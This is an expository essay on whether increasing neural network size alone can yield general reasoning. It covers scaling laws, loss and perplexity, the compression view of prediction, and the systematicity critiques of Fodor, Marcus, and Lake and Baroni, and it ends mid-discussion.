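# Whether model size alone can take neural networks from pattern matching to general reasoning

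## What it means to vary size alone, and how progress is measured

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually changes to improve the predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, while a network for a laboratory experiment may have a few million.

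Larger neural networks have mostly performed better, but people disagree about whether increasing size leads to general reasoning. The compression view is that a large enough network trained on enough human knowledge acquires general reasoning. The distribution view is that a network's competence stays bounded by its training data at any size. A mixed view is that size supplies knowledge and skill, but general reasoning needs something further. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a fair amount of it comes from imprecise terms. "Bigger" often refers to several changes at once, and the standard measure of progress is how well a network predicts, which may or may not track how well it reasons.

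### A network that learns sums

An experimenter could build a text only from lines such as "12 + 7 = 19", where both numbers on the left are whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are 2,500 such lines. The experimenter puts 2,000 of them into the training text and keeps 500 back. In this example, each number and each symbol is one token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes (in real models a token is usually a word or a piece of one).

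During training, the network receives "12 + 7 =" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. The training procedure compares them with the actual next token, 19, shifts every parameter slightly to make 19 more probable, and moves on to the next example. Developers can train on so much text because it already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

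Pretraining is the same procedure on a much larger and messier text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes it as a stage lasting weeks or months in which developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which developers train further, for example by rewarding good answers, before building a product on it.

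A network can get the 2,000 training lines right either by storing each one, which is memorization, or by learning parameters that implement a procedure for addition. Accuracy on the other 500 lines distinguishes the two, because a network that has only stored its examples has no basis for answering "23 + 6 =" if that line was not in its training data. Correct behavior on examples absent from the training data is called generalization.

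The 500 lines are still an easy test because they come from the same source as the rest. That source (pick two numbers from 1 to 50, write down their sum) is the training distribution. "73 + 41 =" falls outside it because 73 is greater than 50, and "twelve plus seven" does because it is written in words. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, but the term is vague unless one also states how the inputs differ from the training distribution.

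A network can also fall between memorizing examples and learning a general rule for addition. One that has seen "12 + 7 = 19" and then completes "7 + 12 =" may have learned only that order makes no difference, which is a real rule but far short of knowing how to add. More parameters give a network more room for both memorized examples and elaborate rules, so the parameter count alone does not determine which it learns.

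### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average surprisal per token over a text that the network did not train on. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the next token is 19 and the network gave it a probability of 0.403, its surprisal is 0.91. If the network had given it a probability of 1, its surprisal would be zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss of 0.91 for its model GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. The perplexity is therefore e^0.91 ≈ 2.5, which means the network is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Code is more predictable than most prose, so this loss should not be compared with a loss on web text. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text,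 split into the same tokens.

No network can reduce its loss below a certain limit. In the corpus of sums, the first number is random, so the best possible predictor can only give each candidate a probability of 1/50, for a surprise of 3.91. The same is true of the number after the plus sign. The predictor can predict the two symbols and the answer with certainty, so they add no surprise. Its average loss is therefore (3.91 + 3.91)/5, or about 1.56, per token. Real text has such a limit too, but nobody knows what it is.

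Average loss can also hide whether a network has learned a skill. A network that has learned the format of the lines but not how to add, and guesses each sum in proportion to its frequency, has a loss of about 4.4 per answer. Learning to add would cut its average loss by 0.88 per token, which is a huge drop. If the same answers made up one token in a million of a web-sized corpus, learning to add would lower the average loss by roughly 0.000004, too little to notice on the loss curve.

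### Parameters, data and computation

Scaling up a model can mean increasing any of three quantities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the amount of computation C, counted in arithmetic operations. To predict one token, a network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND.

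Because of that relation, changing N also means changing D, C or both. A network ten times larger needs ten times the computation to train on the same data, or can train on only a tenth of the text with the same computation. Claims about "size alone" make the most sense with the data fixed, so from here on the phrase means changing N while D stays the same.

The best-known comparison at fixed computation comes from the laboratory DeepMind. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7%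 on Gopher. Gopher did worse despite having four times as many parameters, most likely because it was trained on much less text.

For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by a little over three. Much of the gap seems to come from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and from the small model sizes they studied. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) applies the same count and range of sizes to Hoffmann and colleagues' results and gets nearly the same answer as Kaplan and colleagues. The rule of thumb still in use is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount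 of computation.

### Letting the network grow without limit

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the counterpart of the 1.56 in the corpus of sums. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

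For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and N^0.34 is about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. D is 1.4 trillion and D^0.28 is about 2,517, so the data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. The sum is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

If N grows while the training data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term shrinks to 0.038 at 700 billion parameters and the loss falls to 1.89. As N goes to infinity, the size term vanishes and the loss approaches 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. Perplexity falls from its initial 6.9 to 6.4. The data term stays the same because it does not depend on N. So even on the measure most favorable to it, increasing size alone cannot bring the loss down to the entropy of the text. The older equation of Kaplan and colleagues has a different form and no separate E, but it also retains a data term as N goes to infinity.

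How high the floor is depends on the constants, and the published ones were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the paper had rounded the data exponent too coarsely, and that the original fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Here is what each set implies:

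| Parameters and training tokens | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited, 300 billion | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited, 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited, unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

An infinitely large network trained on Gopher's data would do no better than Chinchilla under the original constants, and slightly better under the corrected ones. Under both sets, unlimited size would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.08. Limited data accounts for another 0.16 of the loss under the original constants but only 0.08 under the corrected ones, where more of the remainder comes from unpredictability in the text itself.

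I would not lean hard on any of these decimals.

An unlimited N is far outside the range of network sizes used in the fit, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that such formulas predict poorly at token-to-parameter ratios that the fitted runs did not cover. The additive form is also open to revision. On one collection of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) extrapolated to larger networks with about a third of the error. These "laws" summarize experiments, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents, and perhaps even the functional form, need not be universal.

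A direct experiment is therefore better evidence than the algebra. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens, allowed repeated passes over it, and enlarged the network. With standard settings, loss soon rose with size, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The larger network was overfitting, which means it learned accidental patterns in its training text that do not recur elsewhere. The team then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, to as much as 30 times the usual value. With this change, loss fell steadily with size, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

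That floor depends on the training method as well as the text. Using the same 200 million tokens of text, Kim and colleagues lowered the projected floor to 3.34 by averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks of 300 million parameters each, and to 3.27 with better settings. The improvement came from changing the method, and enlarging a single network would not have achieved it. A defender of size can fairly reply that today's methods waste data and that a floor under one method is not a fundamental limit.

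Repeating or rewording the text does not remove the limit either. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one, in networks of up to 600 million parameters. The benefit levels off as these extra tokens accumulate, and does so sooner in larger networks. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a finite best network size for any fixed amount of text, beyond which loss rises. Kim and colleagues got a steady decline in loss with stronger weight decay, which suggests that this rise is partly avoidable.

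### Does size help, and is it enough?

People often confuse whether more parameters help, other things being equal, with whether parameters are sufficient for general reasoning. More parameters do reduce loss over a wide range, with shrinking returns and given suitable training settings. The floor on loss doesn't settle whether they are sufficient for general reasoning, because a limit on prediction need not be a limit on reasoning. In the corpus of sums, a network can add perfectly while its loss stands at 1.56, because the remaining loss comes from numbers that nobody could predict.

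Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar distinction, but for computation as a whole. Their weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of computation, and their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that experiments could refute the weak hypothesis, but that it is of little interest by itself, while the strong one cannot be refuted because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. This complaint seems fair, but researchers can address it by naming the task before they train the larger network.

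The choice of score also affects how progress looks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that some abilities seem to appear suddenly because all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a network writes five-digit sums one digit at a time. If it gets each digit right half the time, about 3% of its answers are entirely correct. At 95% per digit, 77% are.

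"Pattern matching" also needs a careful definition, since almost any success can be called that after the fact. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable one. It defines pattern matching as generalization by swapping parts of an input that have given equal results in every context they share. If the corpus also had lines with three numbers on the left, for example, a learner might see "3 + 4 + 10 = 17" and "5 + 2 + 10 = 17". If "3 + 4" and "5 + 2" gave equal results in every other context they shared, the learner could swap one for the other in a line it had never seen. Pattern matching in this sense covers only inputs that can be reached from observed examples by such swaps. The paper's own experiments used random tables instead of addition, so that no rule of arithmetic could help.

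"Reasoning" has no definition as crisp. Researchers mostly work with tests in which stored examples and simple swaps should fall short:

- Altered problems keep the structure of a familiar problem and change its names or numbers, or add an irrelevant detail. "12 + 7" becomes a story about 12 pens in a box, seven more that arrive, and the color of the lid.
- Longer problems apply a familiar rule more often than the training examples did, as in a sum of twenty numbers.
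- Unfamiliar environments withhold the rule. The plus sign might stand for an unknown operation, which the network has to work out by trying things and watching the results.

All of these measures are imperfect. A network that carries out each step correctly 99% of the time will still fail almost one in five twenty-step problems, which reflects unreliability more than ignorance of the rule. Success can also mislead, because the test questions may have been in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this problem among the weaknesses of current evaluations.

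Two commercial models rarely differ only in their number of parameters. The same report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the base model and from extra computation when the model is used. One use of that computation is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI describes this as drastically improving capability without changing perplexity. If a large new model beats a small old one on unfamiliar problems, the result is therefore weak evidence about size unless both models had the same data, further training and computation during use.

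## The case that compressing enough human knowledge produces general ability

Well before test results could settle the matter, some researchers expected scaled-up text prediction to produce general reasoning. They argued that human writing depends on arithmetic, physical causes, other people's motives and much else, so a network that predicts such writing well enough must have learned those things, because nothing simpler would predict as well. Defenders usually put this in terms of compression, since predicting a text and compressing it are mathematically the same task.

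### Who holds the view

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human expertise. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. General methods also prevailed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Advocates of scale often cite the essay, but it only partly supports the compression view. Sutton names two methods that scale, search and learning, and text prediction uses only learning. Sutton also wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, and a network trained on the written record of human discoveries looks more like an agent that contains what people have already discovered.

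Gwern wrote the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, when GPT-3 had just appeared. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train bigger networks, and sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay adds that this also requires enough data and computation.

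Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the view a more mathematical form in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* reproduces a transcript of the talk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the view for the company in November 2026. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. In his account, prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (further training that makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely) then draw out abilities the compressor already has.

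### Prediction as compression

A compressor shortens a file so that someone else can restore it exactly. It gives common things short codes and rare things long ones. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code is −log2 p bits long. That is one bit at a probability of 1/2, about ten bits at 1/1,000, and close to zero when p is close to 1.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) reach this length with arithmetic coding in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final piece is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside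 this piece, and a narrower piece requires a longer fraction. A receiver with the same model retraces the divisions and recovers the tokens. Rounding adds no more than two bits to the whole text.

The total length is therefore the sum of the surprisals in bits. In the corpus of sums from 1 to 50, encoding a whole line takes 11.3 bits with a network that can add, and about 6.4 bits more with one that has learned only how often each answer occurs.

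This equivalence holds for any predictor, so by itself it implies nothing about understanding. The experiments are more suggestive. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed fragments of photographs to between 43% and 48% of their raw size (the paper gives both figures) and recorded speech to between 16% and 21%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A network of 3.2 million parameters that the team trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. The two networks differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Still, broad training on text evidently enabled Chinchilla to detect regularities in images and audio.

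The receiver also needs the model to decompress the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the files in these tests were one gigabyte each. With the model included, the "compressed" file is 140 times as large as the original. Counted this way, every dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save, so compression is a reason to stop enlarging the network when the text is fixed.

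Defenders can reasonably reply that the network's parameters don't have to be sent. Sender and receiver can both start from the same untrained network and train it on each stretch of text as soon as it arrives. They then need to share only the training program and the encoded text. The length of the encoded text depends on the surprisal at every step of training, so a large network is worth using if it learns quickly.

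### Why a rule beats a list

Compression leads toward understanding only if rules are shorter than the data they generate. For example, a list of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, in order, has a million entries. Each is between 0 and 1,998, so at 11 bits per sum the list takes 11 million bits. Encoding common sums with fewer bits than rare ones reduces that to 10.7 million. Also using the rule that a + b equals b + a roughly halves it, because half the entries repeat earlier ones. A three-line program that loops over both numbers and prints their sum takes fewer than 60 characters, or less than 500 bits.

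A short enough list of sums takes up less space than a program that can add. At 11 bits per sum, the two are the same length at around 40 sums. Gwern puts that number far higher for neural networks, guessing that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the web contains many more sums than that, stated or implied. According to this argument, at some point in training the general method therefore becomes the more compact way to lower the loss.

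On this account, a large amount of varied data pushes a network to learn rules, while adding parameters without adding data mostly gives it more room to store lists. Gwern responds that a big network behaves like an average over a vast number of smaller models, whose separate errors cancel out and leave the simple solutions. He acknowledges that researchers dispute this explanation, and whether real networks do move from lists to rules must be tested by experiment.

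Most of language is less tidy than addition, but Gwern describes how the same pressure might work there, starting from an untrained predictor that needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies and the spacing of words brings this to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Around 2, sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains are tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimates that people predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character, which left networks a little over 0.4 bits behind. He writes that "the last bits are deepest" because that gap has to account for everything networks still got wrong, including whether a character in a story is alive and whether ice cream melts in a freezer.

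This is the most appealing part of the case and probably the weakest. The last bits include hard inferences, but they also include birthdays, telephone numbers and the habits of individual authors, all of which a network can learn without getting better at reasoning. Average loss counts a bit saved by memorizing the same as a bit saved by reasoning. Gwern lists this among the reasons for doubt, because a network might keep absorbing surface facts forever, or might need more text than exists before it learned the deeper regularities. Gwern thinks GPT-3 resolved much of this doubt.

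Sutskever adds a reason why learning one thing should help with another. A good enough compressor needs no more bits to compress two files together than to compress them separately, and any saving measures the structure they share. If one file is the web and the other is a set of exam questions with answers, the compressor needs fewer bits to the extent that the web helps it predict the answers. As a test, Sutskever pointed to a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which networks learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better they predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could identify the pictured object from their internal activity, though they did not quite match the best methods at the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

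### What an ideal predictor guarantees

An exact theorem underlies the compression argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible program. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more.

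Let q be the true source of the data, L the length of a program that computes its probabilities, and S Solomonoff's predictor. For any text x,

−log2 S(x) ≤ −log2 q(x) + L

The average includes q with weight 2^−L, so S gives x at least 2^−L times the probability that q does. Taking logarithms shows that S needs at most L more bits than q to encode the whole text, however long it is.

A program about 460 bits long predicts each of the million sums with certainty, so Solomonoff's predictor accumulates at most about 460 bits of surprisal over all of them. Each right answer to which it gives a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit, so this can happen at most about 460 times. For every other sum, the predictor gives the right answer a probability above one half.

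Sutskever claims that deep learning approximates this ideal. A neural network is a circuit, and therefore a small computer. Training searches through the programs that this computer can run, and a larger network comes closer to the perfect compressor. Sutskever prefaced the claim with "if you squint hard enough", a caveat that seems warranted.

The ideal is uncomputable, because finding the shortest program for arbitrary data would require knowing which candidate programs ever finish. Training also may not find the shortest program a network could represent, because it makes small adjustments from a random start and can settle on a longer program that works. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts an objection raised during the talk's question time that the order of the data affects a trained network but not Kolmogorov complexity. The amount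 of data that models need is another sign that they fall short of the ideal. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports an estimate by that model's developers that language models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people.

The theorem also assumes that the data keep coming from the source q. If the plus sign began to mean multiplication halfway through, the true source would be a longer program that describes both rules and the switch, and the theorem would allow correspondingly more errors. Solomonoff's predictor would keep learning after the switch, but a network's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can adapt only to the text it is given. The program length L is also small only in toy cases. A program that generates human writing might run to billions of bits or far more, so the theorem would allow an enormous number of errors.

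Weaker guarantees exist for real networks. If a trained network's parameters can be compressed into few bits, it is one of the relatively few networks that can be described that briefly, so its good fit to the training text is unlikely to be luck. The University of Cambridge's *A Tutorial on Algorithmic Information Theory in Modern ML* cites Lotfi and colleagues (2024), who derived informative bounds of this kind for language models with billions of parameters. Like Solomonoff's theorem, these bounds apply to new text from the same source.

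### What a limited learner can extract

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, which makes it a poor guide to what a real network can learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by considering only programs that finish within a set time. Among these, it chooses the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the length of the data encoded with it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computation can extract, and the rest is noise to that learner.

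They illustrate the difference with rows of 64 black or white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the pattern was so simple that the networks learned it almost at once. Under another, the result looked random and the networks made no progress. Under a third, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks learned more of the structure. All three rules are equally short programs, so they have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity.

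The same work supports the compression view against a common objection, that a predictor of human text can at best match the people who wrote it. Sutskever gives the example of a detective story, whose author can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while anyone who wants to predict the name has to work it out. Finzi and colleagues built an artificial version, in which a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and the network was given the table with parts missing. The network learned to use the parts it had and to estimate the others from the sequence so far. The program did no estimating, so the network had learned a skill that the program lacked.

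A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues fits less well with the view that compression produces general ability. They trained networks on records of the same games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict and led to higher loss. Yet after further training, the networks that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which player stood better, and equally good at chess puzzles. Within a single format, lower loss may well go with more skill, but loss alone doesn't measure how much reusable knowledge a network has gained. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity, their measure of the structure a network can learn from data, doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

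They also use formulas like that of Hoffmann and colleagues to derive a limit on how much structure a model can extract from a fixed body of text, regardless of how much computation or how many parameters it uses.

### Do better compressors score higher?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this connection in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They compared how well 31 publicly available base models compressed text with how well they scored on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. The models came from many organizations and ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. The text consisted of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters or more of each. The team used text from June to October 2023, the newest available at the time, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured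 compression in bits per character, because the models split text into different tokens, and gave every model the same amount of preceding text.

Models that averaged fewer bits per character tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). Scores typically fell within about three percentage points of the best-fit line. Within each area, the correlation was around −0.95. Two models with unusual designs fitted the line as well as the rest.

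Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. A statistical check suggested that their training data had included some of the benchmark questions, so the team left the three models out of that calculation. The fit was much weaker when the text and the tests came from different areas, as with compression of code and scores on common sense. If compression measured one general ability, the choice of text should matter less. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relationship is linear for code, because code has strict formal rules that ordinary language lacks.

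Huang and colleagues go too far in calling the relation a universal principle. They tested only base models on fairly short inputs, and they note that the relation may not hold for models too weak to show the abilities in question. Most of their benchmarks were exam questions and exercises of a familiar kind, where the distribution view would also predict a close fit.

### From correlation to cause

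A developer with more computation and better data will tend to get both lower loss and higher scores, whether or not one causes the other. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Pachocki on the blog thezvi, similarly asks how much of the correlation reflects everything in AI improving over time. To show that compression causes ability, researchers would have to vary compression while holding other factors constant.

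The closest thing to such a test in Pachocki's post comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive when it switched to a base model with lower loss. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation among exam scores, because the models could not have memorized answers that did not yet exist. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since Pachocki does not establish that nothing else changed with the new model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because better data and training methods lower loss too.

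Ability can also rise without better compression. The Qwen models' scores probably did so for a bad reason, but chain of thought brings real gains, and by OpenAI's own figures loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki's explanation is that the later methods draw out abilities already latent in the compressor. That may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because any advance can be counted as support if loss fell and as elicitation if it didn't. Pachocki also expects ever smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as the loss nears its unknown floor, so a big advance could be attributed to even a tiny improvement in loss. A fair test would need a list of what the base model can already do, given many attempts, before the later training begins.

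Even if understanding is compression, it may not require a large network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network that searches directly for short programs that reproduce a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each hide a different rule, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. The best large models now score far higher, and the system starts with hand-written concepts such as movement and counting. But it found its rules through search, which Sutton names alongside learning, without training on a large store of human writing.

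## The case that training data limit a network whatever its size

The distribution view is older than language models and began as an objection to neural networks as theories of the human mind. The objection was that people can apply a rule to anything it covers, while a network applies what it has learned only to inputs that resemble its training examples. The networks in those early disputes were tiny compared with today's, so it matters whether they failed for reasons that still apply to much larger networks.

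### Systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic because people build sentences, and the thoughts behind them, out of reusable parts. A network that had one feature for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated feature for "John as the one loved" would have nothing connecting the two sentences.

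This is weaker evidence against scaling than it first appears. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by building structured representations, they merely implement the theory they were meant to replace. Either way, Fodor and Pylyshyn win the argument about minds. But a network of the second kind would reason systematically, which is what the compression view expects a large network to do.

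### Copying numbers that end in 1

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the objection testable in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had one input and one output for each digit, with ten hidden units (units that are neither inputs nor outputs) in between. After training on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them correctly. Marcus then repeated the training with only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested the network on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s followed by a 0. People whom Marcus informally asked about a five-digit version consistently copied the last 1 correctly.

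The last digit of the correct answer was always 0 in the training data, so the network's answer fits that data perfectly. Marcus accepts this, but he objects that people generalize differently and that this kind of network cannot learn to generalize as they do.

The reason lies in how training changes the weights. After each example, the weight of a connection changes by

learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

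For a connection into an output unit, the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Suppose the learning rate, a small constant, is 0.1, and the last output starts at 0.5 when its target is 0. The error signal is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125. If a hidden unit with an activation of 0.8 feeds this output, the weight between them changes by 0.1 × −0.125 × 0.8, or −0.01. This change lowers the last output, and because its target is 0 in every example, the error signal never pushes it back up.

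The last input is 0 in every training example. The update to each weight leading out of it depends on the error signal multiplied by that input, so the update is always 0 and the weights keep their random starting values.

Adding hidden units does not change this. A thousand more would add a thousand connections from the last input, and training would never adjust them. They would also add a thousand connections into the last output, which training would adjust to produce 0. Success on the other nine digits doesn't help, because the formula for adjusting the connections into the last output uses only that output's target. The outputs share hidden units, but training sets the connections from those units to each output separately. Marcus varied the number of hidden units and the number of hidden layers, and the network still failed.

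Training on another task first did not help in these small networks. Marcus trained a network to copy numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse their digits using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers. It had learned to use the last input for copying, but this did not carry over to reversing.

### What a different encoding or shared weights can do

A network trained to copy binary numbers ending in 0 can fail on numbers ending in 1, but this depends on how it receives the numbers. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, removed the failure in several ways, using five-digit numbers and networks with no hidden units. One way is to swap the symbols, so that the last input is always 1 during training and its weights change. Because these networks only add up weighted inputs, they can produce a constant 1 at the last output only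 by copying the last input, and a network that does this also copies a 0 correctly. Mitchell and colleagues call this a cheap hack, since it works only when a single digit is constant. A more general method is to convert the digits into one number. If 00110 enters the network as 6, the network only has to learn to multiply by 1, which works just as well for 7.

Another remedy is to make every position use the same weights, as convolutional networks do. These are common in image recognition, where a dog should be recognised wherever it appears in the picture. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared two networks trained on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30. The network with separate weights copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, presumably by luck, since training had not changed the relevant weights from their random starting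 values. The network with shared weights copied all of them, because what it learned about copying a 1 in the other positions also applied to the last position.

The network with shared weights has fewer parameters and can compute only some of the functions that the network without them can. So not all neural networks fail this way, which counts against the broadest form of the distribution view. But weight sharing fixed the failure by constraining the network better, without making it larger.

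Marcus anticipated replies of this sort. In Marcus's view, a network that holds a whole number in one unit and passes it on unchanged is a variable with a copy instruction, which defenders of networks hoped to do without. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, states that such networks generalize freely. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restricts the negative result to the standard encoding, which spreads each variable over many units. Whether a successful network counts as manipulating symbols matters much more for theories of the mind than for whether the network can reason.

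A better objection to the remedies is that the researchers supplied the generalization themselves. Mitchell and Bowers worked out which symmetry the task had and built it into the network. Language models already have some of this symmetry because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so a familiar digit in an unfamiliar position is less of an obstacle than it was in 1998. Unfamiliar symbols are harder. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that a broad class of learners cannot extend a rule about identical pairs to new symbols if each symbol has its own input. An encoding that represents symbols with shared inputs makes this partly possible. Language models process most invented words as strings of familiar tokens, so completely new symbols are rare.

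### Familiar words in new combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, extended the dispute to networks that process language. They wrote 20,910 commands with a vocabulary of 13 words, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and trained recurrent networks (which read a sentence one word at a time) to translate each into a sequence of actions. The networks' accuracy depended heavily on which commands were held back for testing.

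| Commands held back | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combination with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks saw the command by itself many times, along with other commands in every combination. "Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also appeared in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while jumping appeared only in answer to the bare word "jump". A person who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" also understands "jump twice", but the networks almost never generalized this way.

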